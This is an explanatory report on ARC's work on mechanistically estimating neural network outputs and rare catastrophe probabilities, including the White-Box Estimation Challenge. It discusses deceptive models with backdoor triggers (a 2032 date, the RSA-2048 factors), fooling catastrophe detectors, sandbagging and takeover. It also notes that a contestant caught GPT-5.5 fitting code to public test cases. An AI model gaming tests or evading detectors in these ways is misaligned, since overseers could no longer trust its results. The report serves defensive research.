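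ARC answered that an estimator only needs as much information as the model has. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it left little everyday use for the estimates, because a model usually has no information about how often strange prompts will trigger the rare output.

Developers could instead have the red team propose whole distributions of inputs, then train the model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe on each one. Matolcsi thought this promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC had in mind. He doubted the ambitious version, partly because it would be hard to write down a distribution of realistic inputs and know it was dangerous without having a single dangerous example. Training against an imperfect estimate could also lower the estimate while leaving the model dangerous.

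At FAR.AI, Hilton answered a similar question about distributions by imagining a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspaper articles from that year, but it might notice that the details don't fit together. They could randomize the president's name and other details they cannot predict, so that at least some combinations would look convincing. If three neurons each check one detail and the model turns dangerous when all three are active, an estimator could detect the danger without being given an input that activates them all.

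A deceptive model could choose a signal that is harder to guess. In an old example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody knew how to factor. The model could recognize the factors because checking them is easy. But any distribution written in advance would give them an astronomically small probability, so training on the estimate would barely affect the model's plan to misbehave. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated form of estimation. Hilton suggested defining a distribution indirectly, such as all inputs whose hash begins with many zeros, even if nobody can produce one. This approach might also cover the factors of RSA-2048, but it would require an estimator that can work with inputs it cannot find.

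Matolcsi's greatest worry was that the estimates might be impossible. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random English words, and it writes at least 100 words in response. How likely is the response to end with "I want to kill you"? A story could reach those words in so many ways that Matolcsi could not see how anyone would add them up. If the model can search the web while it writes, the estimate also has to cover what it might find there.

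ARC again replied that it needed to know only what the model knows, or what training knows. As with explanations, Matolcsi doubted that this standard had a clear meaning. Xu's proposal to update an estimate alongside training is one interpretation, but it was only an outline. If the phrase means the probability a scheming model assigns to having a chance to act, extracting that number is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. This objection is especially damaging because ARC relied on the same phrase to explain why its estimates could be good enough without being fully accurate.

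### Back to simpler networks

At FAR.AI, an audience member objected that real threats would involve long interactions rather than a single input. Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle long outputs and models that run programs, and called this "kind of scarily ambitious". But the team had already moved to networks simpler than a one-layer language model.

Hilton's reason for starting with random weights was that a trained network contains a lot of structure, and an estimator that doesn't sample has to find all of it. A network with random weights has almost none, so the team could look for the best possible algorithm and prove how well it works. In an early case, the team tried to estimate how often all the output units of a single layer with bell-curve inputs are active at once. It found a method whose accuracy improved with computation at least as fast as random sampling's.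 By October 2025 the team was working on networks with several layers, and had turned from rare events to the simpler task of estimating a network's average output.

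## Why did the team adopt random sampling as its yardstick in 2025?

In 2025 the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided that, given the same computing time, an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling. Until then, the team had been trying to estimate mathematical quantities without any way to tell when an estimate was good enough. Eric Neyman, who explained the change in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), believed that the new standard was achievable in principle and that researchers could check it by experiment or proof. It also served the practical purpose of estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

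Hilton gave a similar reason in his talk at FAR.AI. ARC had been judging explanations by formal criteria such as bits of surprise, but it was always hard to say why any particular criterion was necessary. The new approach defines an explanation by the estimates it makes possible, and Hilton questioned what use an explanation would be if it didn't make them possible.

### The plan that needs the estimates

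Neyman started from a simple scheme for aligning a model M, similar to the one Xu had described in 2024. Developers build a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 if M's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. Developers then use adversarial training. They adjust a distribution D of inputs to raise the probability of catastrophe,

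E[C(M(x))] for x drawn from D,

and at the same time adjust M to lower it.

Neyman named two problems with this scheme. First, a model smarter than the detector could produce catastrophic outputs that look harmless. Second, even with a perfect detector, developers would need an efficient way to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and sampling is inefficient when catastrophes are rare.

The new yardstick addresses only the estimation problem. ARC still relied on mechanistic anomaly detection to deal with the fallibility of the catastrophe detector, C. Let A(x) be 1 when C reports no catastrophe, but does so for an unusual reason. Developers would train M to lower the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so M would do well only if its outputs looked harmless for the usual reason. Nobody has built A, so even complete success at estimation would leave developers with a detector that a smarter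 model might fool.

To show how structure can help, Neyman supposed that the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the probability without knowing this structure would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each of the three conditions separately, with about a million samples each, and multiply the results.

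This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden feature of the model triggered all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation of the model therefore has to include any links between the conditions.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account, compares establishing that a model is safe to establishing that a bridge is safe. Engineers give physical reasons, with numbers, why a bridge should survive heat, traffic and storms, rather than relying only on the observation that bridges seldom collapse. Similarly, developers would need reasons drawn from the model's structure to trust a failure rate such as 10⁻³⁰, because no feasible test could establish it. The analogy is weaker for a deceptive model, which could act specifically when all the safeguards are weak, while storms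 occur regardless of a bridge's condition.

### Stating the principle

ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). M_θ now denotes the model and the detector combined, where M is the architecture and θ is the list of parameters. The input x is a string of random bits. This setup still covers structured inputs, such as realistic pictures of animals, because M_θ can include a generator that produces them from random bits.

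An estimator G_M receives the parameters θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. The explanation is a formal object that may be as long and as unreadable as the network. The tolerance sets how much time the estimator has and how accurate it must be. Sampling with 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is about 0.005 for an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise.

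In Neyman's first version of the principle, every network has a short explanation from which an estimator can deduce the average output as quickly and accurately as sampling would. This version fails because the explanation can contain the answer. If the average output is 0.37, the explanation π can be the number 0.37, and the estimator can copy it without using anything about the network's structure.

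To prevent this, Neyman gave the network a second input c, called the context, and required good estimates for a context drawn at random after π is fixed. A context of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible values. An explanation about as long as a trillion-parameter network has room for only about 10¹² numbers, so it cannot list the answers and has to contain something that helps across many contexts. This fix works only when there are far more contexts than parameters, because otherwise the list could fit.

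The version that ARC stands behind is as follows. For every architecture M there is an estimator G_M such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) for which these three requirements hold at every tolerance ε > 0:

1. **Time:** G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. **Error:** E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. **Method:** G_M is mechanistic.

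Here O(…) means "at most a constant times", and E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs. The time limit is roughly the time sampling would take, and the error limit is the error sampling would have. The same explanation must work at every tolerance.

The error limit applies on average because no explanation could help with every context. A context might itself be a complicated program, and π cannot describe the structure of a program that nobody has chosen yet. ARC limits the length of π because it wants computers to learn π alongside θ. ARC also believes that an object's structure always fits into a description about as long as the object itself.

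The statement isn't specific to neural networks. The architecture could be a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that treats θ as a program and stops after a million steps. An estimator that worked for this case would solve the problem for every architecture, because a program can describe any network. The principle also covers games. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) called the conjecture bold and pointed out that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

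### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and π gives no other information. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

100 / 2ⁿ

because it has learned the output on 100 inputs and has no structural reason to think the others resemble them. With 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001.

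If the network outputs 1 on every input, sampling has no error, so the matching sampling principle requires the mechanistic estimate to be exact too. This is possible only if a short explanation shows why the output is always 1. The principle therefore relies on much the same belief as the no-coincidence principle, that such a regularity always has a reason.

In 2026, Winer described the rule for mechanistic methods as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as the whole, so it forbids inferring that two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 sampled inputs. By this rule, Neyman's example of the three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because it uses the model's structure to justify multiplying the probabilities but estimates each one by sampling.

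Winer hoped the rule would help against deceptive alignment by removing the need to trust any component's observed behavior. He added that analyzing a model one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception depends on how neurons interact. He wanted to break a model into pieces that are simple and independent of one another.

A mechanistic method may still use randomness. Winer's example is the Liouville function λ(i), which is 1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and computes λ for 1,000 of them chosen at random. If the 1,000 values add up to 40, the sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the presumption that each value is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and is unrelated to the others. The values not computed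 would then be expected to add up to zero, so the estimate would be 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The two methods use the same random numbers and differ only in how they estimate the values that weren't computed.

Winer acknowledged that the mechanistic estimate would be terrible if its assumptions were false. ARC claims that some further argument would then reveal the mistake, and that π could supply that argument.

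### Does the principle survive without a definition?

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Neyman offered the rule of thumb that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but said it was not entirely correct. At FAR.AI, Hilton said that ARC's researchers could confidently classify most algorithms, with very few borderline cases remaining, but could not yet give a definition others could apply. An audience member asked how the idea differed from the usual one in mechanistic interpretability, which they described as tracing a path through a network's connections. Hilton wasn't sure, but doubted that some of ARC's methods, such as approximating a function with polynomials, involved such a path.

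The missing definition matters because, without the third requirement, the estimator could meet the time and error limits by taking 1/ε² random samples. Banning randomness would not fix this, as ARC had noted in 2022, because an estimator can use a fixed list of inputs and still rely on the assumption that unseen inputs resemble seen ones.

No one can yet prove or refute the principle as a general conjecture. Refuting it would require showing that every mechanistic estimator fails on some problem, but "mechanistic" has no exact definition. Researchers can still use the principle as a yardstick for particular problems. When ARC proposes an algorithm, others can measure its time and error, and can usually see whether it generalizes from samples. ARC has met the standard for several kinds of random problem, including those in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Hilton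 thought that ARC might succeed without a definition, but that having one would make the work much easier.

### Why only match sampling?

Sampling works well because random inputs are usually representative. To explain why a mechanistic method might match sampling, Neyman imagined a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. The circuit has too many possible inputs for this difference to be a coincidence, so it must come from the circuit's structure.

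One possible cause is that different gates share inputs, as in the two-input circuit described earlier. An explanation that records the shared inputs corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first 10 bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. No structure explains the 49%, so π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator then runs the circuit once for each combination and gets the exact average, with about a tenth of the computation that 10,000 samples would take.

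A method with time for only 512 runs can check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for 512 random samples. The improvement is modest because no explanation can predict values that are effectively random. Neyman expected many problems to have some range of computing time in which sampling is nearly as good as anything else, so ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general.

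He hoped that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure than random ones. The safety case depends on this hope, because a mechanistic estimator must do far better than match sampling to be useful against rare catastrophes. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has as much time as a million samples would take. The variance of a single sample is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the principle allows a squared error of up to 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that always returned 0 would have a squared error of only 10⁻³⁶, so it would pass easily without ever giving a warning. An estimate almost a million times too high would also pass. Wu and colleagues noted that sampling is itself worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one over the number of samples.

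One reader of Neyman's post objected that "random sampling" meant the simplest kind, and that importance sampling is often much more accurate. ARC replied that cleverer methods do better by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator could exploit too. The principle nearly implies that mechanistic estimators can match these methods. If we treat the cleverer method as the architecture M and its random choices as the input x, some mechanistic estimator should be at least as accurate as one run of that method, in about the same time. Wu and colleagues, who credit the idea to Neyman's post, state the conjecture for any estimation procedure. ARC's experiments on language models do not yet support this conjecture, since importance sampling did better than the method based on independence. Hilton said that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

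### Why watch the training?

The principle says that a good explanation exists, but that is little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". It replaces an arbitrary list of parameters with the result of a training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation:

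θ = T(s), π = E(s), Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

The limits on the estimator's time and error stay the same, except that the error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and add to π as gradient descent adds structure to θ.

If E takes as long as T, finding the explanation doubles the total running time. Neyman called this an alignment tax of 100%, meaning the extra resources needed to make a system safe, and thought it a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The formal statement allows a much higher tax, because O(…) permits any constant factor, so an explaining algorithm that took fifty times as long as training would also qualify.

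In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thought it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He was much less confident (less than 50%) that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. In the comments, he said that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that did not scale as well as training does.

Cryptography gives a reason to think that studying only the finished model, though simpler, cannot always work. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that no fast algorithm can tell which of several equally long programs with the same behavior it came from. Winer argued that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

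This approach would handle the backdoors that ARC had proved undetectable in 2024, because an explaining algorithm with the training seed also has the attacker's secret key and can describe the backdoor in π. But it would not help someone who has only the finished weights, such as an outside auditor. The developer would have to build the explanation during training or keep a complete record of training.

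Winer wanted the explanation, π, to gain every fact the model learns. If the model discovers that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, π should contain that fact too, so that the estimated risk of a plan to use the chemical goes up. Some people have asked him whether this amounts to training a second model known to be honest. He thought that was very loosely correct, although developers would probably use the second model to align the first and then deploy the first.

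### Trusting and compressing the explanation

The estimator does not have to verify its explanation, as a proof checker would. Neyman imagined a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is, by chance, much higher than its structure would suggest. The explaining algorithm can detect this and record it in π, but it has no short way to prove it. Requiring proof would mean giving the estimator about |θ| times as long to run, or about a trillion times as long for a network with a trillion parameters.

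Neyman accepted unverified explanations because the developer chooses the algorithm that produces them, and the principle guarantees that this algorithm's explanations lead to accurate estimates on average. However, a low average error over training runs still allows a large error in a rare run, which might be the one that produces a deceptive model.

ARC doesn't know what form explanations should take. In the conjecture, the explanation π is just a string of bits. Neyman suggested one approach based on compression. If a network has structure that would mislead a simple estimator, knowing that structure should allow a shorter description of the network. The explanation could then be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network. An estimator designed for networks with no special structure might work on that program, because all the compressible structure would already be gone. Neyman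 was unsure whether an explaining algorithm could find such a program as fast as training finds the network.

Winer still considered compression the best guess in 2026. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines the entire network, but running it means repeating the training. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He admitted that ARC did not fully understand any nontrivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and said that continued failure to produce one would be a major warning sign.

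### What the estimates would be about

The principle assumes that the inputs come from a known source of random bits, but a deployed model receives requests from real people. Developers can learn how often people ask for homework help, for example, only by measuring it. Winer was willing to learn about the outside world from samples because nothing has selected the world to look good to people, whereas gradient descent has selected the model's weights to do so, perhaps deceptively. Developers could fit a statistical model to real requests and then reason mechanistically about how the network responds to inputs drawn from that statistical model.

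A reader of Christiano's post asked how an explanation too complicated for people to read could reveal that a chess program had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that the estimated chance of winning would fall in games where the program wasn't trying, because a full explanation includes whatever makes trying lead to victory. No output would directly identify the lack of effort. Similarly, developers could estimate the chance that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and the number should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. He said this would still fail if the model could take over in a way no investigation would reveal.

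Another commenter doubted that the model contains the important facts. Whether an action is aligned depends on what someone meant, whom it affects and what they would have permitted, and the weights don't determine those things. The yardstick doesn't help determine them either, because it takes the detector's definition of a catastrophe as given. Winer called the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The answer he found most plausible was an AI that keeps its users safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves the hard questions to their future selves.

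## What has the team solved under the new yardstick, and how far is it from trained networks?

By mid-2026, ARC's theory team could match or beat random sampling on several problems whose parameters are all random, such as estimating the average output of a wide, untrained network. Among trained networks, the team had done this only for models with at most 32 parameters, and only by studying each one by hand.

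### Half-spaces

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The team's first problem was to estimate how likely a random point is to lie in all of k random half-spaces in n dimensions, where every boundary passes through the origin. A unit in a network's first layer is active on one side of such a boundary, so this is the same as estimating how often k random units are all active at once.

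Each half-space contains half of all directions, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ. This estimate ignores the angles between the half-spaces. The method the Alignment Research Center described in 2025 accounts for these angles by adding one half-space at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if the point x lies in the t-th half-space, and 0 otherwise.

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply it by h_t for the next half-space.
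3. Replace the product with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest average squared error.
4. After the last half-space, compute the exact average of the final polynomial.

Suppose two half-spaces face directions 60 degrees apart. They overlap in exactly a third of all directions, while presuming independence gives a quarter. With d = 1, the method replaces the first half-space with the function 1/2 + 0.4z, where z is a point's coordinate in the direction the half-space faces. Multiplying this by h₂, the indicator function of the second half-space, and averaging gives 0.33, which is nearly right.

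To compete with 1/ε² samples, the method uses the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, d is 2 for 10,000 samples and 3 for a million. The hard part was making step 3 fast enough, which the team did by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to bell-curve inputs.

The method relies on the half-spaces facing in uniformly random directions. ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

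### Other random products

The half-space problem asks for the average of a product of random factors,

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x)

where the random list c fixes the factors and the average is over x. Other choices of F turn this into other well-known problems. If each factor checks one clause of a logical formula, the average gives the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. If each factor picks an entry from one row of a matrix and x is a random way of matching rows to columns, the average gives the matrix's permanent.

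The team treated all of these in the same way, multiplying in one factor at a time and simplifying the result after each step. The distribution of the remaining factors is known, so the estimator can calculate which components of the current product matter most to the final average and drop the rest. If f is the product of the remaining factors, the estimator keeps the components along the leading eigenfunctions of the kernel E[f fᵀ], and the largest eigenvalue it drops limits the error.

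According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the resulting algorithms roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and for random formulas with three variables per clause. Permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s turned out to be trivial because the terms are uncorrelated. For random matrices of 0s and 1s, the method still does worse than sampling. ARC released this work as internal notes, not a finished paper. The approach works when the factors are symmetric enough for someone to find the important components by hand, but trained networks lack that symmetry.

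### Wide random networks

The team's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wu and colleagues published it in May 2026, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. A network with L hidden layers of n units each computes

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾ x) …)

where each W is an n × n table of weights. The activation function φ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs follow a standard bell curve. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over all the weights the network might have had.

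The algorithm refines cumulant propagation, which ARC had introduced in 2022. The version that tracks only means and covariances handles each layer in two steps. First, it multiplies the layer's input values by the weight matrix W, which turns means μ and covariances Σ into Wμ and WΣWᵀ. It then treats each unit's value as a draw from a bell curve and calculates how ReLU changes the distribution. For example, a unit with mean 0 and variance 1 has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34 after ReLU.

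For the covariance between two different units, the algorithm keeps only the first term of an infinite series. If two such units have a covariance of 0.1, the first term gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, while the exact value is about 0.026. The approximation improves as the network gets wider, because covariances between different units shrink roughly as 1/√n. For a single unit's variance, however, the first term would give 0.25 instead of 0.34, and widening the network would not reduce the error, so the algorithm computes such terms separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton wrote that the team had found these details only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

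Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes about n²/ε² arithmetic operations, and the best version of the algorithm takes about n/ε². Ignoring constant factors, that is 256 times fewer operations for a network of width 256. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε² is at most about 1/n². ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

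In those experiments, they compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples per network. With 4 hidden layers of width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With 8, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling that spread its inputs more evenly improved on simple sampling by at most a factor of about ten.

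Depth is the method's main limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this, while sampling's error does not grow with depth. The method also does badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Even where it needs fewer operations than sampling, it often runs slower, because steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time. The team had not seriously tried to speed these steps up.

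### Rare events and a first attempt at training

The results on rare events matter more for ARC's plan than those on averages. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a unit's value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 random samples would take, but its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

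These events are rare because they require a unit's value to be unusually high, and a nearly bell-shaped distribution predicts well how often that happens. A deceptive model would misbehave because of specific structure in its weights that a random network lacks.

The estimates can also guide training, because a computer can calculate how they change when a weight changes. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, without running either on any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. The researchers suggested that the estimates might become less reliable as training makes the smaller network less random.

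### A public contest

In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for random networks. "White-box" methods use a network's weights. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

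Contestants submitted programs that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average value of every unit in its last layer. AIcrowd counted the arithmetic operations and computed a score for each network, with lower scores being better:

score = mean squared error × max(m, share of the budget used)

Here m limits how much an entry can gain by using less of its budget. AIcrowd's original rules set m at 0.5, but the scores that contestants reported from Phase 1 imply a value of about 0.1.

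The networks changed from round to round, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In both main phases, the compute budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. Phase 2 offered $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. In *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it prefers mechanistic methods to those that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code from language models.

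### What won the first phase?

The organizers reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The participant jamesrahenry (2026) gave a more detailed account in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, which was written with the help of a language model and based on what other contestants had published about their entries.

Many leading entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, spread as evenly as possible over all directions. The usual set had 66,048 inputs, consisting of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. Such a method uses no randomness, but it still assumes that the inputs it runs are representative of the rest, so it is not mechanistic by ARC's rule.

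These are some of the public scores from Phase 1.

| Entry | Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| AIcrowd's reference | Random sampling | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread inputs, corrected with cumulants | 0.91 |
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi's second method | Cumulants only | 16.5 |
| keenanpepper | A learned rule for passing statistics forward | 19.5 |

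The last two entries avoided sampling and scored worse than random sampling. Two entries with far lower scores than ednacob's disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard, and nobody had explained how they worked. Another contestant disclosed that a bug in the operation counter had roughly doubled the effective budget of one of their own entries.

Mechanistic calculations were still useful as corrections. Team Puffi used cumulants to estimate the average values at the ninth layer, compared these estimates with the averages from its 66,048 inputs, and used the difference to adjust the final answer, which lowered the error by 17.6%. The team's purely mechanistic method compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a few patterns. Its error at the last layer was 48% lower than that of ARC's fourth-order algorithm, with about 1/200 of the compute, but still nearly eight times the error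 from the evenly spread inputs.

The Phase 1 results therefore went against ARC's expectation, at least for networks 32 layers deep. However, ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, which a contest lasting a few months may not find. In an experiment, the contestant trim_qewas gave a mechanistic estimator the true averages and covariances at every layer, which would have earned a score of 0.55 in the table's units. Adding each unit's true third and fourth moments would have lowered the score to 0.08, better than ednacob's. A mechanistic method could therefore have won if it had calculated those statistics accurately, but no contestant knew how to do so within the budget.

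### A wider and shallower second phase

AIcrowd said it had made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. Measurements by jamesrahenry, comparing a simple mechanistic estimate with ordinary random sampling at equal compute, suggest that this should help. At width 64, sampling was already doing better at a depth of 24 layers, while at width 1,024 the mechanistic estimate did about as well as sampling down to about 48 layers or more. The two were about equal on the Phase 1 networks. But the leading Phase 1 entries were much better than ordinary random sampling, so these results don't show that a mechanistic method would win Phase 2. A win there would also be little evidence about deeper networks.

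An early Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined the two approaches in a weighted average of 75% covariance propagation and 25% random sampling, which scored about 25% better than its baseline. The idea is that the two methods make different errors, which partly cancel.

Submissions closed on October 17, 2026. AIcrowd first planned to announce results on October 1, and a contestant later gave the date as November 15. Neither phase's final ranking appears to have been public by early December. The final ranking may differ from the public leaderboard, because AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen entry on new networks.

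ARC also wanted to see how far language models could take a problem with a clear numerical score, so it encouraged contestants to use them. Fourteen teams that published write-ups in mid-August all disclosed that language models had helped under human direction. One contestant, keenanpepper, listed Claude Opus 5 as a coauthor. Another caught GPT-5.5 fitting a program to the public test cases and banned it from generating its own tests. A third reported using billions of tokens without personally editing a line of code, and suspected that so many teams had arrived at similar designs partly because they had used similar models.

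### Training one layer

*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output of the simplest trained networks, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, when the inputs follow a bell curve. ARC studied a similar network that also applies an activation function to its output. The average output of that network depends on the whole distribution of the value entering the function, not just its mean and variance.

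In ARC's version of the problem, the first layer's weights stay random and gradient descent trains only the second layer. The hidden layer is much wider than the input. Ordinary cumulant propagation fails here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which training may have made the largest.

The team instead treats the value entering the output function as a polynomial in the inputs. With a single input, a simple case is

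f(x) = ax + b(x² − 1)

For a standard bell-curve input, the mean of f is 0, its variance is a² + 2b² and its third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. With many inputs, a and b become tables of numbers, called tensors, and each term becomes a way of multiplying tensors. Real activation functions need polynomials of high degree, so the sums have infinitely many terms.

The estimator still has to obtain the tensors and add up the terms. ARC solved the first task by supplying the tensors as the explanation π, which has enough room for them if the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples the method has to match. ARC also believed that an algorithm could learn the tensors alongside gradient descent. The second task was unfinished in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up the terms by brute force. Otherwise, the estimator needs a way to identify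 which terms are too small to matter.

Even a full solution would cover only one trained layer in a very wide network. But this is the clearest example ARC has given of what an explanation might contain and how an estimator could use it.

### Very small trained models

ARC also tried to explain whole trained models by hand. *AlgZoo*, from early 2026, presents a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The team spent most of its time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The team wanted to estimate each model's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as it could by testing the model on random lists.

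| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Explained, with an estimate much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Mostly explained, with an estimate roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly explained, with no competitive estimate |

The smallest model compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It divides the plane of all possible pairs (x₀, x₁) into wedges. In each wedge, its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers specific to that wedge. In most wedges, the model is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two wedges, it is right for every pair only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal, and training had made them equal to about one part in 2,000. The remaining difference implies about one error in 13,000 pairs, close to the measured rate.

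By ARC's surprise accounting, this explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the last two wedges. ARC thought this total might match the amount of selection that training had applied, which would make the explanation complete. Checking wedges one by one soon becomes impossible because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter model, the team used approximate symmetries between wedges to keep the work manageable.

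That was no longer enough with 432 parameters, so the team looked for units with recognizable roles. One of the 16 hidden units roughly stores the largest number before the most recent one. Another stores how much the most recent number exceeds that earlier maximum. Others help compute the largest number when one particular position is left out. In the list 3, 7, 5, for example, leaving out the 7 makes 5 the largest, so 5 is the second-largest number overall.

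The team found roles like these for 5 of the 16 units. It also used the idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 units in the trained model had dense connections with no obvious pattern, and small errors in the descriptions added up. The team could not tell from the roles of some units how often the whole model gets the answer right.

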